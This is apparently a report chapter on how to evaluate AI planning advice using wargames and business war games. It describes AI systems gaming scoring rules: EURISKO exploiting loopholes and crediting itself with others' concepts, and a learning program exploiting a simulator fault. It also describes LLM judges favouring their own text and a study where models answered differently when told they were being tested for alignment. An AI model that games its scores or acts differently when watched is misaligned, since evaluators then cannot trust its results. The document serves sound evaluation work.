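Most of this story comes from Lenat, and in a blog post, Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist worries that it is drifting into legend. But a second source from the time confirms that the loopholes were real. In a draft titled *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982), who ran some of the tournament play, complains about unhittable ships, unrealistically fast repairs and weapons that designers bought only to absorb damage. He adds that missiles weighed nothing, that their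 launchers never ran out, and that some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

Housman's draft also says that armoured "rocks" with nuclear missiles had been winning tournaments that year, and Lenat reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet. Human players were evidently finding some of the same gaps in the rules as EURISKO. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament, but a copy of Housman's draft from February survives in a computer directory with Lenat's initials, so he probably knew months earlier what they were considering.

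Lenat wrote that most of EURISKO's findings concerned the fine structure of the rules, and that this was no problem because he wanted to win a tournament. He didn't claim to have learned anything about naval warfare. Other designers had applied rules of thumb from real life, and their common sense, which EURISKO lacked, had kept them away from the loopholes. This is a warning for anyone who tests AI advice, because a game that has worked well for years with human officers may have worked partly because the officers didn't try ridiculous strategies.

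### How a plan comes to fit the game

Lenat set out to win, but a developer can produce advice that exploits a game's rules without meaning to, most directly by training an AI system in the game used to test it. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), a study of combat simulators for AI research, describes a learning program that earned reward by driving armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Nobody had told the program to do this, but a fault in the simulator allowed it. That fault was easy to see on a map, but an overgenerous figure for night searches would be harder to notice.

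Training on records of play carries a similar risk. Yin and colleagues took all the questions for their benchmark, which compared people with AI models, from one Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. A model trained on those records would learn the platform's quirks along with whatever strategy the records contain, and a high score on the benchmark could come from either.

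A developer can also tune a plan to the game just by selecting among drafts. Suppose an AI writes 100 drafts, the developer runs each through a simulation, and the sponsor receives the one with the best score. A draft's score is its real quality plus the game's error, so the top-scoring draft is likely to have both high quality and a large error in its favor. Suppose the drafts' real quality typically varies by 10 points around the average and the game's error also varies by 10, independently. The best of 100 will then score about 35 points above the average draft, but only about 18 of those points will reflect real quality.

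If human staff write a single plan that is really 20 points better than the average AI draft, it will score about 20 in the game, because nobody selected it by score. The AI's plan beats it by 15 points in the game but is actually slightly worse. Replaying the AI's plan in the same game would remove only the part of its lead that came from dice.

Repeatedly submitting an order to one judge does the same thing on a smaller scale. If an umpire accepts a doubtful order 40% of the time and the rulings are independent, a planner that can reword and resubmit it twice has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting it accepted, even though the order is no better.

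EURISKO shows that a program can exploit a scoring system with little intent. It kept a score for how useful each of its rules had been, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept climbing. According to Johnson, the rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### Writing for the judge

When an AI system rules on the moves, the wording of an order can matter as much as its content. Epstein reviews the research on AI judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that such judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own text. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that judges that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. The judges in these studies are now old, and they graded answers to questions, not military orders, so the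 size of these biases in a wargame is unknown.

In the quarantine exercise, an AI adviser writes fluent, thorough orders, while a tired officer writes "frigates hold at the line". If the umpire is an AI model from the same company as the adviser, it could favor the AI's plan on every turn because of its length and style. Unlike random errors, this bias wouldn't cancel out over many runs.

Some rulebooks reward players for what they write, even without an AI judge. In Epstein's exercise, players set their own odds, so a player does better by claiming a 90% chance of success than by claiming 60%. Having more arguments for an action than against it can add as much as 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and a model can write twenty arguments in seconds. Epstein's players followed a script, so none of them tried to exploit these rules.

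The evaluator can limit the damage in advance. Every order should fit the same form, say 80 words and no more than three reasons, and the odds should come from the umpire or a table. If an AI umpire compares two texts, it should see them in both orders. Epstein cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller judges from different companies was less biased than one large judge. Judges can still share a bias, such as a preference for long orders, and Epstein also cites Roy and colleagues, who found that judges can agree closely and still be easy to exploit.

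To measure how much the wording of the AI's orders affects the umpire's rulings, the evaluator can take thirty orders from a finished run, have someone cut each to its bare instruction, and ask the same umpire to rule again with the same dice rolls. If many more rulings change than when the umpire rules again on the full text, the AI was winning some battles because of how its orders were written.

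### One sentence about a test

An AI adviser may also change its advice because it is in a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied 20 language models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change a policy. The prompts gave five forecasts, each low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations of forecasts.

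Chupilkin then reran everything with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Across the 12,800 answers, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, a drop of 13.4 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.2). All 20 models became less willing. The smallest drop was 5.4 points, for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so it answered zero almost regardless of the facts.

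The sentence also changed which facts affected the model's answer. The table shows how much the answer moved when each forecast went from low to high. The changes are in standard deviations of the model's own scores, so that the general drop doesn't distort the comparison.

| Forecast is high | Ordinary prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
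| Civilian casualties | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military casualties | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties came first for 12 of them. The models clearly gave less weight to success, public support, soldiers' lives and money, while the change in the weight they gave to civilian casualties was small enough to be chance.

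These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model judged the blockade and the quarantine in the same way, and the blockade was more likely to stop the weapons but would kill many more civilians. Under the ordinary prompt, the blockade leads by 1.14 − 0.81 = 0.33. With the added sentence, it trails by 0.09, which is nearly a tie. An evaluator who announces a test might therefore receive a recommendation for the quarantine, spend months playing it and declare it sound. In a real crisis, nobody would add the sentence, and the same model might recommend the blockade, which the evaluator had used only as a comparison.

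That example goes beyond what Chupilkin's experiment tested. His models gave a single number with no briefing, and the forecasts were only "low" or "high". The sentence was also unusually blunt and mentioned human values, which a wargame invitation wouldn't do. Chupilkin doesn't know which of its words had the effect. A model that recognises a wargame from words like "Blue" and "turn 3" might become more aggressive, since no one dies in a game. Chupilkin says his results show a reaction to being tested but don't establish deception.

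He proposes comparing an open test with a less obvious one. For the quarantine, the evaluator could send the AI the briefing through the channel staff use for routine work, in the usual format and with no mention of a game, then send the same briefing labelled as an exercise. The evaluator should send each version at least ten times, because answers vary. If the AI recommends the quarantine nine times out of ten in one version and four in the other, the evaluator should play the plan that came from the routine request and tell the sponsor about the difference. Simulated players need the same check. A model playing Red that knows it is in a safety test may be far too peaceful, which would make boarding Red's freighters look safe.

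### Four checks on a winning plan

A plan that wins without exploiting loopholes should keep most of its lead when the game changes in ways that wouldn't matter in a real naval battle. The evaluator should freeze the plan before any of these checks, because an AI that may revise its plan after every rule change can pass them all and still be exploiting the game. The new rules broke EURISKO's 1981 designs, for example, but another search gave it a new fleet and presumably a new set of loopholes.

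After the developer has finished training and choosing prompts, someone outside the project should write a scenario the AI hasn't seen and keep it offline. This tests the adviser, since a plan for one strait won't fit another. The AI and the human planners each get one attempt at a plan for the new crisis. If the AI won easily in the old scenario but has no lead in the new one, selection probably explains much of the original win. To test the frozen plan, control can change details of the old scenario that shouldn't matter, such as which of two similar ports the freighters use.

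Changing the turn length can show whether advice exploits the rules. If Blue's frigates depend on boarding a ship and leaving before Red can write new orders, the tactic should fail when turns last one day. Control has to convert the odds to match the new turn length. A patrol with a 60% chance of finding a freighter in a three-day turn should have about a 26% chance in each one-day turn, because 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.6. If control leaves the figure at 60%, the chance over three days rises to 94%, which improves the quarantine for a reason unrelated to the timing of Red's orders.

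A new umpire rules on the saved orders with the same dice, and the evaluator counts how many results change for each plan. The new umpire should be somebody who has never seen the plan or its drafts, and an AI umpire should come from a different company. Epstein notes that British guidance on influence wargames already recommends rotating adjudicators.

To check whether a plan won by exploiting the rules, the evaluator lists the steps that led to the win and asks subject experts whether each would work outside the game, without telling them which plan the AI wrote. For Lenat's fleet, the list would include launchers that never run out of missiles and a laser that soaks up damage, and any naval officer would reject both. Control then removes the doubtful steps and plays again. The experts should be asked about each step because, if they are asked whether the whole plan looks sensible, they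 may reject anything unfamiliar. For example, the players who jeered at Lenat's fleets were wrong about who would win.

These checks need extra runs, and results from a small number of runs can mislead. If the quarantine succeeds in 9 of 12 runs with three-day turns and in 4 of 12 with one-day turns, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, so chance might explain the drop. The evaluator also has to test the blockade under the changed rules. A harder game lowers both plans' scores, so only a larger fall for the quarantine points to an exploit.

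### When the trick would work

Some tricks that look like exploits would also work in reality, and an evaluator who rejects every odd plan will lose them. Red's surprise attack in Millennium Challenge, for example, was more unexpected than physically unrealistic. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) argues that learning programs may find tactics that senior commanders would overlook, because the commanders have mostly had the same training and similar careers and so tend to think alike. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, noted that chess players learned new tactics from computers after centuries of human play.

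The chess example is weaker than it looks because the rules of chess completely define the game, so a tactic that wins in the program also wins at the board. A wargame's rules only approximate a war, and a program that searches hard enough will find the places where the approximation is worst. The study in which armour crossed impassable ground claims a more modest benefit, that learning programs can help find faults in a simulator for its designers to fix. An evaluator could do this deliberately by having a program look for faults in the quarantine game for a week before any human plays it.

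An odd plan can also combine an exploit with an insight. Lenat's fleet relied on the idea that many cheap, tough ships can outlast a few expensive ones, which an admiral might take seriously. But the fleet won by such a margin partly because missiles were weightless and sunk ships came back for the next round. Housman's draft proposed giving missiles a weight and launchers a limited supply of them. Playing the 1981 fleet unchanged under such rules would have shown how much of its advantage remained.

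Suppose that in a quarantine game, the AI has Blue's frigates turn off their lights and radar and wait beside a fishing fleet, and this plan catches twice as many freighters as the staff's plan. One expert thinks the tactic is sound, but another thinks the fishing boats would report the frigates by radio within an hour. Another hundred runs wouldn't settle this, because the game's result depends on what the control team assumes about the fishermen. The navy could test the assumption by sending two frigates out among its own country's fishing boats for a night and listening to what the crews say on the radio.

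## Business war games and the evidence for their value

Companies cut prices, launch products and enter markets all the time, and within months they can see how their rivals responded. Business war games are therefore a good place to check whether advice that wins in a game also works outside it, though hardly anyone seems to have used them that way. Such checks are harder for governments. A navy can test some game results at sea, for example by sending two frigates out among fishing boats for a night, but no government will order a quarantine just to check a game's result.

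### A game about a price cut

Consultants adapted wargames for companies in the mid-1980s. *Dynamic Competitive Simulation*, a strategy+business article by three consultants from Booz-Allen, which sold such games, describes events lasting about three days with 60 to 80 managers. In *The Perception of Business Wargaming Results Among Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Community*, Kowalik (2021) says games usually last three or four rounds.

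In an invented example, an AI system advises a maker of coffee machines to cut the price of its main model from €100 to €90. A game to compare this advice with leaving the price alone might go like this.

1. Analysts write a briefing book on each company, with its costs, factories and sales force, so that no team can spend money its company doesn't have.
2. The organisers split the managers into teams that play the firm, its main rivals and the customers. Control plays the regulator and everybody else.
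3. Each team decides on its prices, products and investments for the coming year. The firm's team cuts its price.
4. The customer team compares the offers and awards market shares. It can tell a team why it didn't buy.
5. A spreadsheet turns the shares into profits. Control returns the results to the teams, and the next round starts from there.
6. After the last round, the players agree on recommendations for the board.

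If customers buy a million machines a year and each costs €60 to make, a firm with 30% of the market makes a profit of €12 million at the old price. If it cuts the price and its rivals don't react, the customer team might give it 42% of the market, for a profit of €12.6 million. If the rivals match the cut, the firm still has 30% and its profit falls to €9 million. The price cut is therefore the better plan only if the chance that the rivals match it is below one in six.

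The customer team matters as much as the rivals because it judges the outcome without fixed rules. If it had awarded 38% instead of 42%, the cut would have lost money even without a reaction. A company with good sales data can replace the team with a statistical model of demand, but the model won't show why customers find an offer confusing. In one of the Booz-Allen games, a company launched a fully integrated service and expected to dominate, but the customer team disliked it because it seemed to reduce their flexibility.

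The largest game described in the article was for a government-owned electricity company facing privatisation. About 90 people played out 15 years of the national market in three days. Six teams played the company and its competitors, and a seventh played three groups of customers. The chairman and the chief executive took part, which probably made it harder for their subordinates to ruin the company in the game.

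### How companies differ from armies

A company can study its rivals closely by looking up their prices and often their accounts, buying their products and hiring their former employees. But the people playing the rival in a war game are still the company's own managers, and may react as their own company would.

Rival companies can also gain or lose together, which tempts them to cooperate, but competition law limits this. In most countries, rivals may not agree on prices, so a company can't invite its real competitors to play themselves in a game about pricing. If the teams in a game agree with each other to raise prices, the resulting plan would be illegal. Control should keep the teams apart and pass on only what a real rival could see, such as a published price.

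Business war games can also be checked against real events sooner. A rough check on RAND's Baltic games came seven years later, with the war in Ukraine, while the coffee-machine maker would know within a few months whether its rivals had matched its price cut.

### Success stories and satisfaction

Most published praise for business war games comes from people who sell them. Booz-Allen consultants report that a maker of defence vehicles found in a game that its best partner was a small company it had already ruled out. They say the alliance was very profitable, but nobody knows how much the manufacturer would have earned with its next-best partner. An energy company stayed out of a new market because of its game, so there was no outcome to compare with the game.

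The consultants add that their games have often been predictive, though they weren't meant to be, but they don't list the predictions or the misses. Their claim that Admiral Nimitz had predicted in the 1930s virtually all the Pacific battles is a reason for caution, because it goes beyond what he claimed and doesn't fit the 1936 rules that Curry examined. McKinsey Quarterly, also published by a consultancy, likewise recommends war games as a remedy for "competitor neglect", the habit of planning as if rivals will do nothing new.

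Kowalik, a management researcher, surveyed the members of a professional association for competitive intelligence in 2017. He e-mailed 12,566 addresses and got 227 replies, under 2%, and warns that the sample isn't representative. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 98 agreed that war games generate valuable insights, but only 65 of 115 agreed that companies carry out the actions developed in the games. Among those who compared costs with benefits, 55 thought the benefits were larger and 25 thought the costs were.

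The less flattering answers are more informative, because people who work with a method have little reason to criticize it. Kowalik asked what share of war games prove worth the effort, and 46 of the 87 people who answered put it below half. On expectations, 49 of 99 said companies expect more from the games than they get, while 13 said the opposite. These answers are still opinions, and 99 respondents had no practical experience of a war game.

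### Studies with something to compare

Scherpereel (2003), in *The Impact of Business War Games*, tested participants before and after a game and found significant changes in ten of twelve measures of how they thought about business decisions. He had no comparison group, so an ordinary three-day seminar might have produced the same changes. The study also doesn't show that the new way of thinking was better.

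Montgomery and Clark, in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, come closer to measuring performance. They asked teams in Markstrat2, a marketing simulation, which rivals they were reacting to and which rivals they thought had reacted to them, then checked the teams' answers against each other. Teams were generally poor at spotting reactions, and those that missed one did significantly worse. This supports paying attention to rivals, but the study measured success only inside a simulation.

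The best evidence remains the role-playing research that led to Green's conflict forecasts. Armstrong and Hutcherson (1989), in *Predicting the Outcome of Marketing Negotiations*, recruited 92 Wharton students by offering $10. Most were MBA students with at least three years' work experience. Pairs of students read about one negotiation and predicted its outcome together, then role-played a different one against another pair. The person running these sessions didn't know the real outcomes or what the researchers expected to find. Armstrong ran a smaller experiment with ten undergraduates two years later.

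Two of the cases, the appliance maker's supermarket plan and the journal's royalty dispute, concerned marketing. Green later reused the supermarket case. The table combines the new results with Armstrong's earlier ones.

| What really happened | Role-players right | Unaided pairs or groups right |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets accepted the appliance maker Philco's plan to sell through them | 75% of 12 | 3% of 37 |
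| A journal's editors and its publisher failed to agree on a contract | 42% of 24 | 12% of 25 |
| Both | 53% of 36 | 6% of 62 |

Two pairs in the same negotiation counted as separate forecasts, so the 24 forecasts for the journal came from only about a dozen negotiations. Role-playing also took longer than the unaided forecast and always came after it, when the students had warmed up. There were only two marketing cases.

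Forty percent of the unaided pairs predicted that the journal's editors would offer to buy the journal's name from the publisher. None of the role-playing groups predicted this, and the real publisher quickly rejected the idea. If an adviser had recommended the offer, a role-play would have exposed its weakness in under an hour.

The Philco case shows the opposite danger. The role-players correctly forecast that the supermarkets would accept the plan, but that didn't show whether Philco should have offered it. Armstrong and Hutcherson mention in a footnote that other appliance makers soon matched the plan, and that it proved a bad decision for all concerned. Nobody in the role-play had played a rival manufacturer. A business war game with a rival team and a second round would at least have prompted the players to consider how competitors might respond.

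A web search turned up no controlled studies of business war games, and three searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 turned up none that checked simulated rivals against real companies' moves. Companies may have unpublished studies of this kind. The best published anecdote is still Contact Energy's role-play of its competitors.

Executives may not see much point in collecting evidence of war games' value. Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, found that executives seldom try to forecast rivals' reactions, mainly because they expect little return from doing so. Without such forecasts, a company can't compare predicted reactions with actual ones.

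### Language models as competitors

Consultancies now offer simulated rivals as a cheaper alternative to workshops that take three days of managers' time. Fortune's *Strategizing with AI* (2025), a column by one former and four current employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes a BCG platform on which language models play competitors, customers and regulators. At a life insurer, the simulations produced three of the same recommendations as workshops and added two new options. One of the new options was more staff training in emotional intelligence and AI literacy, which would suit almost any company. The comparison shows that the models agreed with the managers, but not that either had foreseen what other insurers would do.

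Implement Consulting Group's *The synthetic market as competitive infrastructure* (2026) advises clients to calibrate such agents on past events before relying on them. The advice is sensible, but the piece reports no results, and a model may reproduce the outcome of a well-known price war from its training data instead of predicting it. Entrepreneur UK's *Strategic Simulation Is AI’s Next Frontier for Enterprise Decision-Making and Leadership* (2026) promotes a start-up called Principle, whose platform is supposed to show how competitors and regulators may respond to a decision. Both pieces present sellers' claims, and neither includes a record of forecasts.

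Independent studies give reasons to doubt that a simulated rival will be as tough as a real one. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms that each chose how much to produce, with the price depending on the total. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash level, the price at which no firm could gain by changing its output alone. The bigger firms held back production and the smallest took advantage. But in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), one pricing agent undercut its rivals and earned more than their learning algorithms allowed for. A coffee-machine maker testing a price cut could therefore get excellent or ruinous results depending on which simulated competitor it faced.

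*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that models in recent tests could write coherent business plans but struggled to respond to competitors. In one of those tests, described in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models make decisions for a battery company in a widely used teaching simulation.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), the most thorough comparison with real executives, compared a model's answers with 6,075 survey responses from finance chiefs of public companies between 2002 and 2025. The model predicted individual answers reasonably well, and better when it had more information. But it had each person's earlier survey answers, which a company won't have for its rival's finance chief, and it predicted executives' expectations rather than their actions.

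### A scoring record

A company can test its war games by recording their forecasts as probabilities before it acts, then comparing them with what happens. If the team playing a rival matches a price cut in seven out of ten games, the forecast is a 70% chance that the rival will match it. Most companies play only once, so they can ask each player for a private estimate afterwards and take the median. Managers who weren't in the game should answer the same question, because the game is worth paying for only if its forecasts are more accurate than theirs.

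A record might look like this, with invented entries.

| Written on | Firm's move | Question | Game | Managers | Checked on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Price cut of 10% | Will the main rival match it within 60 days? | 70% | 30% | 15 May | Yes |
| 9 June | Cheaper model | Will the main rival launch one by the end of the year? | 20% | 40% | 31 December | No |
| 1 September | Longer warranty | Will any rival copy it by the end of the year? | 60% | 50% | 31 December | No |

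The wording has to be precise enough that no one can dispute it later. For example, "match" could be defined as a price within 3% of the firm's for at least 30 days.

The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The game scores 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.16, and the managers average 0.30. Three entries are too few to show that the game forecasts better. If its forecast is really closer than the managers' two times out of three, it takes about 70 entries to have an 80% chance of showing it. A company that makes six such moves a year would need almost twelve years to collect them. A consultancy with dozens of clients or a vendor of simulated competitors could do it in one or two, and the vendor's clients could ask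 to see the record.

Armstrong and Hutcherson expect role-playing to help only when a company plans a big change that the parties have little experience with. The record should therefore include a third forecast, based on how often the rival has matched price cuts before. Where prices change every week, that forecast may be as good as one from a war game.

Cancelled plans are a harder problem. If the company drops every price cut that rivals match in the game, its record will contain only the cuts that rivals did not match in the game. The company can then discover false reassurance but not false alarms. It should at least log the plans it dropped, with the forecast that led it to drop each one.

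Unlike a government, the company can also carry out both plans. If it has 20 sales regions, it could cut the price in ten chosen at random, leave it unchanged in the others, and compare profits after six months. The comparison would estimate the real difference between the plans and show whether the game had ranked them correctly. The test works best if rivals set prices region by region, because a rival with one national price may ignore a cut in ten regions but match a nationwide one.

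## A test worked through from plan to report

Suppose the government with the smuggling problem runs a complete test of the AI's quarantine and its own staff's blockade. All figures in this example are invented.

A defence ministry that may buy a company's AI planner pays a university wargaming centre to evaluate it. The AI and the staff each write one plan from the same briefing. The AI receives the briefing through the ministry's routine channel, so nothing marks it as a test. An editor then puts both plans into the same format. The ministry sets a score out of 100, half for missiles kept out and half for deaths avoided. A run succeeds if Blue has at least 60 points on day 60.

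### Deciding beforehand what each result means

Before the first run, the evaluator and the ministry sign this table.

| Stage | Result | What it will mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated players, 200 runs per plan against each of two opponent models | Blockade ahead by 10 points or more against both | Stop; the advice isn't worth the cost of human games |
| | Anything else | Go on to human games |
| Human players, 12 pairs of games | One plan wins 10 pairs or more | That plan "did better" in this game |
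| | One plan wins 7 to 9 | The evidence "leans towards" it |
| | Six each | "No difference found" |
| New umpire, same orders and dice | The leading plan still wins at least 7 pairs | The verdict stands |
| | It wins 6 or fewer | The verdict drops to "no difference found" |
| New scenario, 4 pairs | The author of the leading plan wins 0 or 1 | The verdict covers the first scenario only |
| | It wins 2 or more | The verdict stands but gets no stronger |

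The last stage can reveal a problem, but four pairs are too few to confirm that the AI is the better planner. If the AI's true win rate is 75%, it has only about a 5% chance of winning fewer than two of the four pairs, so a result that bad would be a serious warning. If the AI and the staff were equally good planners, the AI would still pass, by winning at least two pairs, 69% of the time.

### Screening with simulated players

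The evaluator starts with the vendor's simulation software, in which the vendor's own model plays Red by default. The quarantine succeeds in 124 of its 200 runs (62%) and the blockade in 100 of its 200 (50%). The standard error of that 12-point difference is about 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points.

The evaluator replaces the model playing Red with another company's model, changes nothing else and plays 400 more runs. The quarantine succeeds in 109 and the blockade in 103. The quarantine leads by 3 percentage points, with an interval from 7 points behind to 13 ahead.

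The swap shows that the first interval was too narrow, because it allowed for luck within the runs but not for the choice of opponent. It doesn't prove that the vendor's model played too weakly against the plan, since luck alone could produce the 9-point difference between the two leads. Pooling all 800 runs would give a lead of 7.5 points and an interval just above zero, but the evaluator has tried only two opponents, and a third might put the blockade ahead.

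The logs are more useful than the totals. Red's captains stopped for a frigate in 85% of about 1,200 encounters when the vendor's model gave their orders, and in 60% when the other model did. The human games therefore have to record the orders people give their captains. In 2 of the 400 quarantine runs, Red hid missile parts in grain ships, and two customs experts think this would work.

*Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026), by the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse, recommends this order, with many quick AI runs followed by a few well-designed human games on the branches that matter. He describes his own practice and offers no data. He also warns that models produce plausible but wrong rulings, so someone should read a sample of the 800 runs before trusting their totals. The report should list the runs as simulation, in line with NATO's definition of a wargame.

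### Twelve pairs of human games

Twelve Red teams of three people play one day against each plan. Six teams face the quarantine first, and every run gets a new Blue team of three. That makes 24 runs and 108 players, mostly mid-career officials and graduate students.

The quarantine scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs. If each plan were equally likely to win any pair, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 598 times in 4,096, so the sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. With ten wins, the *p*-value would have been 0.04.

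Under the signed table, the evidence "leans towards" the quarantine. Someone at the ministry will probably suggest playing a few more pairs, since one more win would have earned the better grade. The evaluator should refuse and keep to the planned twelve. The result is still useful to a leader who has to choose, because a person who started with no opinion would now put the chance that the quarantine is the stronger plan in this game at about 95%.

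The human Red players' captains stopped in 41 of 66 encounters (62%). On this decision, the second model was a good stand-in for people, but the vendor's model complied much too often.

Two Red teams think of the grain ships, and the quarantine loses both of those pairs. The evaluator finishes the planned games without telling anyone about the trick, then recruits four new Red teams, explains it to them and plays four extra pairs. The quarantine loses all four. The evaluator leaves these extra pairs out of the count of nine and reports them on a separate line.

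### A second umpire and a new strait

The umpire makes 240 rulings across the 24 runs. A month later, she judges them again without seeing her earlier answers and changes 12 (5%). An umpire who has never seen either plan then judges the same orders with the same dice and disagrees with 22 of her original rulings (9%). Most of these changes cancel out or make no difference, but one pair of runs now favors the blockade. The quarantine still wins 8 of the 12 pairs, so the test's conclusion doesn't change.

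The pair that moved depended on how long it takes to search a freighter. The first umpire allowed half a day and the second allowed a full day. Of the 240 rulings, 31 involve search time, and neither umpire has data on it.

For the new scenario, an outsider writes a crisis set in a different strait, with no friendly port nearby. The AI and the staff each get one attempt at a plan, and each wins two pairs. According to the table, this result leaves the verdict unchanged.

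### The verdict

The evaluator's summary might read like this.

> Against human opponents, the evidence leans towards the quarantine over the blockade. The quarantine scored higher in 9 of 12 pairs, but two equally good plans would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. We tested the assumption that Red's captains stop when a frigate signals. About six in ten did, and the quarantine still did better. When we changed the umpire, the quarantine won 8 of 12 pairs. We found one serious failure. The quarantine lost every time Red hid missile parts in grain ships, so we advise against ordering it in its present form. We did not test how long a search takes at sea, how quickly real ministers authorise warning shots, or what happens after day 60. In the one other crisis we tried, the AI's plan did no better than the staff's.

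If the report had concluded only that "the AI's plan won", the navy would have gone out with a gap in the quarantine that Red could use every week, so the hedging is needed even though a minister may find it annoying. If the AI now adds grain inspections, the new plan needs its own games, because inspections take up frigates and may delay food shipments.

The summary avoids the word "validated" for the reasons Bartels gave. NATO Allied Command Transformation adds that a wargame generally shouldn't come last in a programme of analysis. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the US Government Accountability Office, reports officials' view that nobody should use a single wargame to justify a major decision. The ministry should therefore follow the game with a different kind of test. The navy could borrow a freighter, hide some crates aboard and time a boarding party, which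 would settle the question that divided the umpires.

### What the report should disclose

Much of the following list comes from published guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence tells designers to list their assumptions, work out how the sponsor will use the results, and keep an audit trail of decisions and the reasons for them. NATO's handbook adds the reasoning behind each ruling. In War on the Rocks, Bartels asks designers to explain any rule they change during play and to describe the game's limits, so that readers who weren't there can judge the findings. The lines on discarded runs and the comparator matter because the game compares two plans.

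| The report gives | In the quarantine test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Who paid, who ran the game and what else they sell | The ministry paid; the university has no contract with the AI company |
| The comparator and the effort behind it | A blockade by six staff officers, with the same briefing and one draft, like the AI |
| The players and how they were recruited | 108 in the main games; none has served as a minister |
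| Assumptions the designers fixed | No third navy intervenes; allies lend their ports |
| Rule changes during play | None |
| Rulings overridden, and by whom | Two, by the game director, both helping the blockade; undoing them changes no pair |
| Runs discarded | None; one blockade run stopped on day 40 and counts as it stood |
| How far the umpire could depart from the tables | 20 percentage points, with a written reason |
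| The umpire's noise | 5% of rulings changed on a second judging, 9% with a new umpire |
| Rulings behind each finding | 240 for the overall lead, 66 encounters for the captains, 14 for the grain ships |
| Who has to respond | The deputy minister, in writing, within 30 days |

Several of the lines about the umpire come from the *adjudication statement* that Epstein proposes for any test judged by an AI. It has eight items: the method, the judge, the instructions the judge received, agreement between judges, the judge's share of the score, any audit by humans, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and the noise floor. The description of an AI judge should include its exact version, its settings and the software that runs it. Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment, but he hadn't recorded the model versions or the temperature. Under human audit he wrote "None", which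 is still better than leaving the line out.

If fixed rules settle 85% of a score and a judge decides the rest, replacing the judge can move the total by at most 15%. Epstein adds that this could still reverse the ranking of two close competitors. The 15% limit is little reassurance in the quarantine game, because the umpire helps determine almost every missile hit and every death.

The last line of the table is there because sponsors can ignore reports. In a Russian naval game of 1902–03, the players concluded that the best way to defeat Russia's Pacific squadrons was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. Admiral Rozhestvensky umpired the game but doesn't seem to have paid attention to the final report, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Japan attacked Port Arthur that way in February 1904.

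Reports also help people who weren't involved. GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide approach to managing wargame data. It had a central repository, but most sponsors didn't have to use it, and several officials responsible for wargames hadn't heard of it. As a result, nobody could properly compare many games on the same adversary. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations, but a buyer of AI planners shouldn't assume somebody else is collecting the results.

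### When the vendor tests its own advice

If the AI company had run this test itself, it could have published the results of the first 400 runs. The 12-point lead and the interval would have been accurate, and the company would have had no reason to change the opponent after a good result.

A vendor can also choose which tests to publish. If it runs ten comparisons between equally good plans, there is about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) that at least one shows its own plan significantly ahead. Readers can't detect this from the reporting checklist unless the vendor also has to list every test it started.

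Defence buyers already have a version of this problem. Officials at a US military command told GAO that a wargame run by an aerospace contractor left them wondering whether the contractor was using it to promote systems it sold. GAO doesn't say whether their suspicion was correct. Contractors told GAO that they separate their wargaming staff from the staff who deal with acquisitions. That may work for people, but an AI company could use one model as adviser, opponent and umpire, and it can't separate parts of a model the way contractors separate staff.

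Proprietary software makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't see how the game reaches its results. Officials at several defence organisations told GAO that they preferred government-developed systems. The evaluator in the example used the vendor's simulator for all 800 runs. That was convenient, but the ministry should at least have insisted on seeing the rules.

Moving the test in-house doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Defence officials told GAO that some internal teams may also be biased, because they want to spare the sponsor embarrassment or because senior leaders expect a certain answer. In the quarantine case, the officers who wrote the blockade plan may suspect that the planner will replace them. Neither they nor the vendor should choose the Red players.

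A reasonable arrangement is to let the vendor run as many simulations as it likes while preparing its advice, then have it submit one sealed plan. An outside evaluator chooses the scenario, the opponents and the umpire, and receives the same fee and publishes the report whatever the result. The vendor can attach a signed reply. Even then, the vendor shouldn't build its sales pitch on the game. Gordon reports in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that Becca Wasser made a similar point about the Pentagon, which she said should be cautious about using wargames alone to argue for a concept or capability.

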